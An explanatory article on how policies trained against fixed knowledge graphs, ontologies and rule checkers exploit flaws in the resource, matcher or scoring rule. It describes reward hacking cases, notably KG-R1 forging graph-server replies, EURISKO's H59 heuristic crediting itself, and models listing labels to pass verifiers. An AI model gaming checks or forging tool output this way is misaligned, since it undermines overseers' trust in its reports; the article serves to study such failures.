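# How policies exploit fixed knowledge bases and ontologies used as reward signals

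## How a knowledge base is turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, a program assigns the output a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high reward more likely. For many language models, the reward comes from human ratings or from a second model that imitates them. Some developers instead use a fixed body of structured knowledge, such as a database of facts, a medical vocabulary or a set of rules, and reward outputs that agree with it.

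Knowledge bases used as reward signals are incomplete and partly wrong, and the programs that compare outputs with them also make mistakes. A system can therefore earn reward without doing what its designers wanted, and training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. Researchers call this reward hacking. The form it takes here depends on how developers compute the reward from the knowledge base.

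### Triples, graphs and ontologies

Here, a *resource* is any fixed knowledge base, ontology, database or rule base that a program scores outputs against. Most resources store facts as *triples* of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity). *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, character in, Star Trek). A knowledge graph represents each entity as a point and each triple as a labelled arrow between two points. An ontology adds general structure, such as a hierarchy of types (an actor is a person, a person is a living thing) and constraints on relations (a person can marry a person but not a thing).

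Three resources come up again and again in this field:

- UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System, merges medical vocabularies so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one identifier. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains it, and NLM (2026) counts about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies in the 2026AA release.
- Freebase was a general-purpose graph written mainly by volunteers. It went offline in 2016, but extracts from it became standard test material for graph reasoning.
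- Wikidata is a general-purpose graph that anyone can edit, hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. It changes constantly, whereas a training run that relies on a downloaded copy works with the facts of one particular day.

A toy graph of seven triples is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| Stored triple | The facts |
|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) | Wrong: her birthplace was Warsaw |
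| (Marie Curie, awarded, Nobel Prize in Physics) | Correct, but the graph has no triple for her Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| (Kazakhstan, capital, Nur-Sultan) | Outdated: the city took back the name Astana in 2022 |
| (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, worked at, University of Paris) | Correct |
| (Pierre Curie, worked at, University of Paris) | Correct |
| (University of Paris, located in, Paris) | Correct |

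### The policy and the group-relative advantage

The *policy* is the system being trained, a function that assigns each input a probability distribution over possible outputs. For a language model, the input is a question and the output is a whole text containing reasoning and a final answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(y)], the average reward over the training questions and the outputs y that the policy generates for them.

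Much recent work on language models does this with an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy generates a group of outputs (64 in the original experiments). The scoring program gives each output a reward r, and the algorithm converts the reward into an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an earlier algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline for each output. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drifting away from a reference model.

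Because the group's mean reward is subtracted from each reward, only differences within the group matter. Suppose the policy answers a question about Marie Curie's birthplace eight times, saying Warsaw seven times and Paris once. Under the toy graph, Paris gets a reward of 1 and Warsaw gets 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the single wrong answer receives an advantage of about +2.65 and each correct answer about −0.38. If all eight answers are Warsaw, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and don't change the policy. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a small constant in the formula that prevents division by zero.

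### Three ways to compute the reward

Looking up the final answer is the simplest method. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, write the rule as follows, with G standing for the graph:

R = 1 if (source, relation, answer) is in G, and 0 otherwise

For the query (Kazakhstan, capital, ?), the toy graph gives Nur-Sultan a reward of 1 and Astana 0. The reward depends only on the endpoint, so a guess and a careful derivation that reach the same endpoint get the same reward.

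Other developers also score the reasoning. One method stores a chain of triples that leads to the answer with each training question, and measures how much of the chain appears in the model's written reasoning. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) divides the number of triples that the reasoning fully matches by the number in the stored path, so a model that reproduces two triples of a three-triple path earns 0.67. It combines this score with a reward for the final answer. Some versions of this path-alignment reward count only the names that occur in the path. *Lung-R1* (2026), which trains a model to diagnose lung disease, uses a program to extract the medical claims from the model's reasoning and check each one against a graph of lung medicine. The score is the number of supported claims plus half the number of partly supported or synonymous ones, divided by the total number of claims. Ten claims,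 six of them supported and two partly supported, earn 0.7. Because the *Lung-R1* score is divided by the number of claims the model makes, extra unsupported claims lower it, whereas extra text can never lower a model's coverage of a stored path.

A knowledge base can also consist of rules, which let a program check an output without a stored answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses small logic problems, each with facts, if-then rules and a goal. The model states whether the goal follows, and a checker tests any proof the model offers. A valid proof earns a reward of 1, and asserting without proof that the goal follows earns a separate amount that the experimenters set.

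*Anchor* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate business software. When the agent has finished, a program tests the state of the software against a fixed catalogue of named checks. The reward is 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h, where c is the percentage of checks passed on the business plan's feasibility, o is a score for how good the plan is, and h is the percentage of documentation and isolation checks passed. If any feasibility check fails, the o and h terms are dropped and the agent gets less than 25 points out of 100. Certain violations reduce the reward to zero.

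*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a constraint is reliable evidence that an answer is invalid, but satisfying all the checked constraints does not establish that it is correct. For example, a rule that a country's capital must lie inside the country would reject Paris as the capital of Kazakhstan but accept Almaty, which is a Kazakh city but not the capital.

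### From DeepPath to language models

*DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) was the first to use reinforcement learning to find chains of relations in a knowledge graph. Its system took the starting entity and the target as input and learned which relations to follow from one to the other. The reward was +1 for reaching the target and −1 otherwise, plus terms that favoured short paths and paths unlike those it had already found.

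Later that year, *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) introduced MINERVA, a system built for a harder task. MINERVA receives only a starting entity and a relation. At each step it follows one of the arrows leading out of its current position or stays where it is, and at the end it earns 1 if it has reached the correct entity and 0 if not. For instance, to find out who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Malala Yousafzai, it can follow the arrow from her to the 2014 prize and then from the prize to Kailash Satyarthi. The system was meant to use the facts in the graph to infer missing ones. Lin and colleagues then identified two weaknesses in the reward. A correct answer earns nothing if the graph lacks the link, and the system can reach a correct answer along a *spurious path*, a chain of facts that does not support that answer.

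These early systems followed stored links and stopped on stored entities, so their choice of entity was always clear. Language models write free text, so when researchers began training them on graph feedback, they needed a program to work out which entities and facts a text refers to, and that program became a new source of error.

*RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models for medical dialogue. It gathers the relevant facts into a small graph and computes the reward by simulating a flow of information between the entities in the question and those in the response. This improved diagnostic accuracy more than a method that uses feedback from an AI model. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) used a graph based on UMLS to generate 24,660 multiple-choice questions, each with a stored path through the graph. It trained a 14-billion-parameter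 model on 19,660 of these by imitation of worked examples and on the remaining 5,000 by GRPO, with one reward for choosing the right option and another for overlap with the path. The model answered 83.62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for a version trained by imitation alone on the full set. *KG-Hopper* (2026) trains small models to query a graph while they reason, and its reward includes a bonus for each query.

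This approach appeals to builders mainly because it needs no human labelling. Yan and colleagues describe the shortage of human preference labels as a major bottleneck in specialised domains, and Kansal and Jha make a similar point about expert annotation of reasoning steps. A graph supplies both the questions and the answer key. Checking answers with a lookup or a comparison of two sets is also much cheaper than paying a clinician to do it.

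A reward based on a knowledge base also appears objective, because the standard comes from a published vocabulary or database and, if the comparison is a fixed program, the same output always gets the same score. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) reward clinical answers for naming the right UMLS concepts. They suggest that such a reward is harder to game by hedging or padding than a learned one, but they have not tested this. Consistent scoring also does not make the stored facts true. In the experiment by Kansal and Jha, the training questions, the rewards and the evaluation are all based on the same graph, so a wrong triple could raise both the reward and the test score. The gain of almost eight points does not rule that out.

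The ontology signal can also be weak by itself. When Tanna and Jindal removed the language-model judge that normally contributes most of their reward, their 3.8-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer exactly on 59.2% of questions, compared with 68.0% after plain supervised training. With the combined reward, the model reached 70.0%, but the test had only 500 questions, and the difference from supervised training was not statistically significant.

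### Resource, matcher and scoring rule

A reward of this kind has three parts. The resource holds the facts, concepts or rules. The *matcher* is a program that maps an output onto the resource and checks whether they agree. The scoring rule turns the matcher's results into a number, the *resource reward*. A flaw in any one part can produce a bad reward, even if the other two work perfectly.

Tanna and Jindal use UMLS as the resource in the ontology part of their reward. It provides a common vocabulary for comparing the model's answer with a reference answer from a medical exam. The matcher is an entity linker from the software package scispaCy, which finds medical terms in a text and assigns each its UMLS identifier. The scoring rule is F1, an overlap measure equal to twice the number of shared identifiers divided by the total number in the two texts. On a sample of clinical text with known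 labels, the linker had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67, so more than a fifth of the identifiers it assigned were wrong and it missed a third of those it should have found. These are linking errors, so they would occur even if UMLS itself had no mistakes.

Matching is hard because names are ambiguous. In the toy graph, "Curie" could be either of two people. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) breaks matching into recognising a name in the text, deciding which of several possible entities it refers to, and linking it to that entity's entry in the knowledge base. Cruder matchers only search for a string of letters, so they miss some correct answers and reward some wrong ones. The toy graph correctly gives Pierre Curie's birthplace as Paris, but a search for "Paris" would give no reward to the answer that he came from the French capital, and would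 reward the answer that he came from Lyon and not from Paris.

The scoring rule can fail even when the stored fact is right and the matcher works correctly. If the rule awards 1 whenever the right city appears anywhere in the answer, a list of fifty cities that includes Paris earns the full reward for Pierre Curie's birthplace. In a milder case from *Lung-R1*, a claim that the matcher classes as synonymous with a graph entry can earn half as much as one it classes as fully supported, which rewards the policy for copying the graph's wording.

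Errors in the knowledge base need different repairs from errors in the code that checks answers against it. A wrong triple for Marie Curie's birthplace has to be corrected in the knowledge base, because a better entity linker or a new reward formula won't fix it. A string search that ignores the word "not" has to be replaced, even if the knowledge base is accurate.

### Closed-world and open-world scoring

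Every reward of this kind also needs a rule for answers the resource does not contain. *Closed-world scoring* treats them as false, while *open-world scoring* treats them as unknown. Nickel and colleagues give the example of a graph that has no arrow from Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. The closed-world reading is that he did not appear in the film, while the open-world reading is that he may or may not have. They consider the open-world reading justified because knowledge graphs leave out so much, and a film's entry may list only the main actors.

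The basic lookup rule is closed-world, meaning that it treats any fact missing from the graph as false. The toy graph stores only Physics among Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, so a policy asked to name one of her prizes gets 0 for Chemistry, just as it would for Literature. Overlap scores can also penalize correct answers that are missing from the graph. The complete and correct answer "Physics and Chemistry" gets an F1 of 0.67, while "Physics" alone gets 1. A rule that measures only the share of stored prizes named would give both answers 1, but it would also give 1 to an answer that lists every Nobel category.

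The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that Nickel and colleagues say is common in training models on graphs. It treats a missing triple as false only if the graph already has some value for that entity and relation, and as unknown otherwise. This works well for relations with a single value, such as a birthplace, but badly for prizes, because the one stored award is enough to make the Chemistry prize count as false.

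Open-world scoring still has to produce a number, since the training algorithm cannot use "unknown". A developer can leave such outputs out of the update, or estimate how likely they are to be true. Lin and colleagues chose to estimate. With R_b for the basic lookup reward, their rule is

R = R_b + (1 − R_b) · f(source, relation, answer)

where f is the score that a separate model, trained beforehand on the graph's facts, gives to the proposed triple. A stored answer earns 1 as before, and an unstored one earns f. If f were 0.6 for Chemistry and 0.05 for Literature, the policy would now have a reason to prefer the true answer. The price is that part of the reward again comes from a learned model, which can be wrong in ways of its own. The formula also leaves stored errors alone. Paris still earns the full 1 as Marie Curie's birthplace, and Warsaw earns whatever f assigns to it.

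## What counts as exploiting the resource

A policy that gives Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace earns the full reward under every scoring rule described so far. The answer is wrong and training makes it more likely, but the policy may simply have learned a false fact from a bad source. Exploitation therefore means something narrower than earning reward for a wrong answer.

The *intended reward* is what the designer would pay if the designer could see the truth and judge the reasoning. A *false positive* is an output that earns the resource reward but would not earn the intended reward, and a *false negative* is the reverse. Under the toy graph, Paris is a false positive for Marie Curie's birthplace and Warsaw is a false negative. A policy *exploits* a resource when, over a set of questions:

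- training raises the average resource reward,
- the average intended reward falls, or stalls below the level that the same training would reach with a flawless reward, and
- a flaw in the resource, the matcher or the scoring rule explains the gap.

The set can be all the training questions or a class of them, such as every question about capitals. A single question is too small a set, because every wrong entry a policy memorised would then count as exploitation.

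Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the two rewards part ways. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for training against an automatic checker.) Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If acceptance earns 1 and the checker never rejects a correct output, the average resource reward is p and the average intended reward is p(1 − q). The resource reward rises while the intended reward falls if, at some point in training,

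p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more outputs. Suppose p rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If q rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the share of correct outputs drops from 45% to 35%, which is exploitation. If q rises only to 0.20, the share of correct outputs grows to 56%. This is not yet exploitation because the policy is getting better at the task, even though accepted wrong outputs have risen from 5% to 14%.

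The definition also covers false negatives, which are common with knowledge graphs, although the formula leaves them out. A developer who watches training sees p but not q. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, including every output, reward and parameter, would be the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong. Showing that a policy exploits the resource therefore requires information from outside that record, such as an expert's audit of accepted answers.

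### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising one reward could make a policy worse by another. They call two rewards *hackable* if some two policies exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders. With J_R for the average resource reward and J_I for the average intended reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

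J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_I(π) > J_I(π′)

Two rewards are clearly unhackable if one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same average reward, or if they are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist on a rich enough set of policies.

The proof is simplest when policies can be mixed, meaning that a policy can toss a weighted coin to choose which of two other policies to follow. If two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst policy, and mixtures of these two cover every level of reward in between. For any other policy, one mixture matches it on the intended reward and one matches it on the resource reward. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. The two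 mixtures must therefore be the same for each policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The result holds for any set of policies that has "volume", meaning it includes every small adjustment to at least one policy's probabilities. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that any reward has a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the behaviours of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. Two policies always lie on a line, so they fail this condition. If two rewards each rank one of the policies above the other, they are equivalent when the rankings match and hackable when they don't.

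The toy graph shows both cases. It includes Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but not her prize in Chemistry. The policies below are asked to name one of her prizes.

| Policy | Resource reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always Physics | 1 | 1 |
| Always Chemistry | 0 | 1 |
| Always Literature | 0 | 0 |
| Physics half the time, Literature half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rewards never rank any pair of the three "always" policies in opposite orders, so they are unhackable on that short list. Adding the mixed policy makes them hackable, because it scores higher than "always Chemistry" on the resource reward and lower on the intended reward. Language models are much closer to the rich case than to a short list, because they sample their outputs and training shifts the probabilities by small amounts.

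By this standard, one missing prize is enough to make a resource reward hackable, and practically every real resource reward is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues also write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, training would tend towards "always Physics", which gets the maximum score on both rewards. Their definition counts any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach. Exploitation requires training to move from the better policy to the worse one.

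### Noise, false facts, tampering and forgery

A matcher that fails at random also pays for wrong answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and the output. Suppose random errors pay for a wrong output with probability a and refuse a correct one with probability b. A policy that is correct a share c of the time then earns on average

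a(1 − c) + (1 − b)c = a + (1 − a − b)c

If a + b is less than 1, the expected resource reward increases with c, so it ranks policies exactly as correctness does. No policy can gain from the errors, although training may take longer. Random errors also keep the same rate throughout training, whereas the rate of a systematic error can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Learning a false fact from the graph involves a systematic flaw, but the policy takes no shortcut. If the graph has the wrong birthplace for Marie Curie and the policy has no other information about her, it gives the stored answer, as the designer wanted. It doesn't learn a method that would earn undeserved reward on other questions.

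Tampering means changing the resource, or the record of the reward, instead of the answer. An early example comes from EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts using heuristics (rules of thumb), which could also create and modify other heuristics. The program scored each heuristic's worth on a scale up to 1,000. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that a new heuristic, H59, quickly reached 999. He found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

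Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between the two imprecise. The line is clearer for a fixed resource, because outputs scored against a read-only copy of a graph cannot alter its triples. A live copy of Wikidata would not give the same protection, because anyone can edit it.

In forgery, the policy writes a fake reply from the resource and leaves the resource itself unchanged. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces KG-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that queries a graph server and reads the replies before it answers. KG-R1 is normally trained with a version of GRPO, but when the researchers used PPO instead, the policy began to write the server's replies itself. Asked who directed the film *Inception*, it wrote a suitable query and then a reply in the server's format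 that listed Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its final answer named Nolan as director and the other four as co-directors. The critic, PPO's second network, could not distinguish the forged replies from real ones.

One term of the reward is 1 if any correct entity appears anywhere in the retrieved information. A forged list of names could earn that reward if the scoring program counted it as a real reply, and a longer list would have a better chance. With PPO, accuracy fell from 82.75% to 59.62% on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions about Freebase, and from 65.31% to 35.66% on the harder set CWQ. Forgery may not account for the whole drop, because the PPO run also left out the rewards for each step's format and queries. Removing those rewards under GRPO was enough to reduce accuracy to 69.29% on WebQSP and 52.03% on CWQ.

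The policy in KG-R1 could forge server text because it could write in a place reserved for the server. The forgery did not depend on a wrong or missing triple, so better data would not prevent it. The training program has to track which text the server sent.

### Reachability

A flaw affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. How easily the policy can do so is the flaw's *reachability*. The wrong triple about Marie Curie rewards the policy only for answering Paris when her birthplace comes up. The policy can exploit a scoring rule that rewards any list containing the right city on every question about a city. Errors tied to a feature of the output are easier to reach than errors tied to one question, because the policy controls its output but not which questions it gets.

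Suppose one output in a thousand contains a feature that the checker wrongly rewards. With groups of 64 outputs, as in the original GRPO experiments, the chance that a group contains at least one such output is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6.2%. If the checker rewards the feature on every question, the feature will be rewarded in about 62 groups over 1,000 questions. When only one output in a group earns a reward, it gets an advantage of about +7.9, so each discovery has a strong effect. If the checker rewards the feature on only one of the 1,000 questions, there is a 94% chance that a full pass through them won't reward it at all.

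An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the checker. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that accepted any output containing the word "python". Two models learned to exploit it. A third, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never produced the word and learned about as well as it did with an accurate checker.

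Errors tied to output length were also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any output within a set length range, the share of wrong outputs it accepted mostly stayed below 30%. The share was higher for wide ranges and for ranges around 300, roughly the average output length under an accurate checker.

### Hard cases

The toy graph wrongly lists Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace. A policy that has only memorised this answer has learned a false fact but is not exploiting the graph. It may instead have learned to answer every question about a scientist's birthplace with the city where the scientist worked. In the toy graph, that habit earns full reward for both Marie and Pierre Curie. With a correct graph, it would fail for Marie, and the lower reward would discourage it. If the wrong triple helps the habit spread and answers about other scientists get worse, the policy is exploiting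 the graph.

Suppose a model gives Astana as Kazakhstan's capital in ordinary conversation but Nur-Sultan in training, where an outdated knowledge graph rewards that answer. If the change is limited to this question, the policy has only learned to repeat one outdated entry. It becomes exploitation if the policy learns to give old names in general, so that its answers get worse on all the questions where the graph is out of date. But if the designer wants the policy to report what the stored copy contains, Nur-Sultan is the right answer and giving it is not exploitation.

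A policy can give a correct answer with invented reasons. For example, it might say that Pierre Curie was born in Paris and cite a parish register that doesn't exist. A lookup of the final answer gives a reward of 1. If the designer wants only the birthplace, the intended reward is also 1. If people will rely on the explanation, the output is a false positive, and the flaw is in the scoring rule, which ignores the reasoning. If training then raises the share of correct answers, but every additional correct answer comes with invented reasons, the resource reward rises while the intended reward stays the same. This is exploitation even though the answers have improved.

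### Can a policy game a fixed, human-curated resource?

Tanna and Jindal suggested that an ontology-based reward would be harder to game than a learned one. A stronger version of the idea is that nobody can game a fixed resource written by people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policy cannot change the resource.
2. People who know the subject wrote the entries, so the entries are true.
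3. The matcher is a fixed program that compares outputs with the entries correctly.
4. An output that agrees with the entries has done the task.
5. So the policy can raise its reward only by doing the task better.

The policy cannot change a read-only copy, which rules out the kind of tampering H59 carried out. But the claim that the entries are true is false if the resource contains even one wrong birthplace or outdated capital.

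The matcher can be wrong even though it is fixed, as the errors of Tanna and Jindal's entity linker show. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes defects in the checking program as an especially concrete kind of loophole. For example, a code checker that accepts printed output as evidence of correctness can reward an incorrect program. The paper proposes looking for such defects before training by feeding the checker unusual inputs.

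An output can pass every check and still miss the task, even when the entries are true and the matcher is correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. Models trained against automatic checkers often listed each train's direction instead of giving a rule. The labels were correct, and the checker accepted them.

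EURISKO, a program that invented heuristics, is an older example, in which the fixed resource was a rulebook. It designed fleets for a naval war game set in space, with more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical analysis that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. EURISKO arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won the 1981 national tournament. Lenat had helped by discarding its bad ideas after every 12 hours or so of running time. One loophole it exploited was a rule that a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet.

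Lenat wanted to win, so by his standards EURISKO succeeded. But he also wrote that most of its discoveries concerned the details of the rules and might have little application to real naval design. If a navy had used the same rules to reward good ship design, EURISKO's fleets would have counted as exploitation.

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward with an independent estimate from GPT-4o, using 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Models hacked a fine-tuned language model used as a checker, while a rule-based checker remained stable. This supports Tanna and Jindal's comparison with learned rewards, but it is weaker evidence for knowledge graphs. A maths problem usually has one final answer, which the answer key contains, whereas a graph may store only one of two prizes. A language-model checker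 without the fine-tuning was also stable, so the difference was not simply between rules and learned models.

One drawback of keeping the checker fixed is that its errors stay the same throughout training, so the policy can keep trying until it finds them. Moya and colleagues held the checker fixed in both their theory and a language model experiment, and the reward still rose while correctness fell.

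### Does the policy have to represent the flaw?

In everyday speech, someone who exploits a loophole knows about it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* comes close to this sense when it describes the lists of labels as reward hacking and "not a failure of understanding". It found the shortcut in models trained against automatic checkers, including GPT-5, but not in others such as GPT-4o. This difference suggests that training encouraged the shortcut, though the models also differ in other ways. It does not show that the models represent how the checker works.

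The definition does not require a policy to understand the flaw it exploits. If a spurious path earns MINERVA a reward, training will strengthen that path whether or not MINERVA has any representation of the lookup rule. The condition that Moya and colleagues derive contains only the probabilities of different outputs and how they change, so it is the same whether a policy worked out the flaw or found it by chance.

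The models that learned to exploit the "python" error suggest that exploitation can happen without such a representation. They started writing Python-like code followed by made-up results, and their arithmetic collapsed, because training had reinforced the whole style of answer in which the word usually appeared. A policy that had learned that the word alone earned the reward could have added it to an otherwise correct solution.

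Whether a policy represents the flaw still affects its behavior elsewhere. A policy that has only learned to list cities will probably keep listing them when nobody is scoring its answers. One that represents what the checker accepts could list cities only when it predicts a check, or look for a similar weakness in a different checker.

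## Missing facts

Under closed-world scoring, a true answer missing from the knowledge graph earns no reward, just like a wrong one. If another answer in the same group earns a reward, training makes the true answer less likely.

Suppose a policy is asked four times to name one of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, and it says Chemistry twice and Physics twice. The toy graph stores only the Physics prize, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives each Chemistry answer an advantage of −1 and each Physics answer +1. With a complete graph, all four answers would get a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change, so the whole update comes from the missing triple. The policy can still answer this question correctly by saying Physics, but it has partly unlearned the Chemistry prize, which it needs when someone asks for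 all her prizes.

A graph that is missing more facts can do less damage. If it stored neither prize, all four answers would earn 0 and the policy would not change. The policy unlearns an unstored answer only when the graph stores another answer to the same question, so relations with several values, such as prizes or citizenships, are the most at risk.

Some reward functions also penalize unlisted answers. Kansal and Jha give a reward of α when the model picks the stored option and −β when it picks any other, with β larger than α. If this were the only reward, the penalty would make no difference under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any pair of rewards into the same advantages. But they add a reward for overlap with the stored path. An option that is true but missing from the graph can then earn the same total reward as the stored option only if its path reward is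 higher by α + β, which is harder when the penalty is larger.

### How incomplete the large resources are

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge base's recall for a query as the fraction of true matching facts that it stores. In the paper's example, a small knowledge base lists Marie Curie's Physics prize but not her Chemistry prize. It stores two of her awards, so if she received 37 in all, its recall for her awards is about 5.4%.

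The clearest figures on missing facts in a large knowledge graph are for Freebase. In *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering* (2014), West, Gabrilovich and colleagues counted how many of the roughly 3 million people in Freebase had no value for a given relation, then repeated the count for the 100,000 people users searched for most often.

| Relation | Has a value, top 100,000 | Has a value, all 3 million people |
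|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 87% | 29% |
| Nationality | 79% | 25% |
| Education | 37% | 9% |
| Spouses | 32% | 8% |
| Parents | 23% | 6% |
| Ethnicity | 14% | 1% |

An empty spouse field may be correct, since many people never marry. Everyone has a birthplace, so the birthplace row shows real omissions. The count also misses some gaps, because a person with one stored nationality counts as covered even if two others are missing.

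A single figure for Wikidata would be hard to define. Razniewski and colleagues point out that recall only makes sense where people can agree on the full list of true facts, which is possible for the members of the United Nations but not for Albert Einstein's hobbies. Researchers therefore estimate the coverage of particular classes. One method treats each edit as a random draw from the real world:

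estimated total = D / (1 − f₁/n)

Here D is the number of entities of that class already stored, n is the number that appear in a sample of edits, and f₁ is the number that appear exactly once. If Wikidata held 900 paintings by an artist, and 50 of the 500 paintings in the sample appeared only once, the estimate would be 1,000, so 100 would be missing. On Wikidata, this method and similar ones converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested.

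Other researchers asked crowd workers to establish the true facts for a sample of people, then trained rules to predict whether Wikidata and YAGO, another general-purpose graph, had a complete entry. The rules scored between 90% and 100% on F1 for nine of the ten relations tested. They scored lower on marriage, because it is hard to tell whether someone has had more spouses than the graph lists.

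Developers often cite a biomedical resource's size instead of its coverage. UMLS contains 3.53 million concepts, but that count does not measure what share of medical knowledge UMLS covers. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) calls size "only a very coarse proxy for completeness". The best evidence on how gaps in a medical graph affect training comes from an experiment that deliberately created the gaps.

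### Famous people and conventional answers

The Freebase figures suggest that closed-world rewards favour well-documented subjects. Suppose a user asks a policy to name any physicist and give that physicist's birthplace. If the policy picks someone from the top 100,000 and states the birthplace correctly, Freebase can confirm the answer in 87% of cases, compared with about 27% for everyone else it covers. Training would then favour famous people, even if the policy knew the others equally well.

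Generating questions from stored triples creates the same tilt, because developers can't generate a birthplace question for a person whose birthplace isn't stored. The top 100,000 people make up about 3% of the people in Freebase but have about 10% of the stored birthplaces, so about 10% of the birthplace questions would be about them.

The reward favours whichever facts editors happened to record about a person, and these are often the best known. A policy that learns to give only those answers can leave out other true ones without lowering its reward, and can sometimes even raise it. In the toy graph, for example, "Physics" earned a higher F1 than "Physics and Chemistry". These effects follow from how the reward is calculated and from the coverage figures, but their size in real training would also depend on the questions and on what the policy had already learned.

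### Estimating the missing facts

Lin and colleagues studied how an agent encounters missing facts during training. Their agent walks through a graph from which they removed some facts for later testing. One graph is a small extract from UMLS with 135 entities and 46 relations. They list 5,216 facts for it, while *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists 6,529 for the same benchmark, which suggests that about a fifth were held out.

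Over the first 20 passes through the training data, Lin and colleagues tracked how often the agent reached a false negative, meaning an answer that is in the full graph but not in the training graph. The measure leaves out true facts missing from both graphs, so it understates the problem in that respect. However, the UMLS extract is unusually dense, averaging almost 39 links per entity, so the rate may not carry over to sparser graphs such as WN18RR, a graph of relations between words that averages about two.

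Their repair is the reward R = R_b + (1 − R_b)·f, which uses the score from a learned model f when the lookup reward R_b is 0. The model assigns each entity and relation a vector (a list of numbers) and uses these vectors to compute how plausible a triple is. It stays frozen while the agent trains. Lin and colleagues compared the full system with a version without f, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the system's ranked list, here multiplied by 100.

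| Graph | With f | Without f |
|---|---|---|
| UMLS extract | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| Kinship (family relations) | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| FB15k-237 (from Freebase) | 38.2 | 35.1 |
| WN18RR (words) | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| NELL-995 (from web text) | 78.8 | 78.4 |

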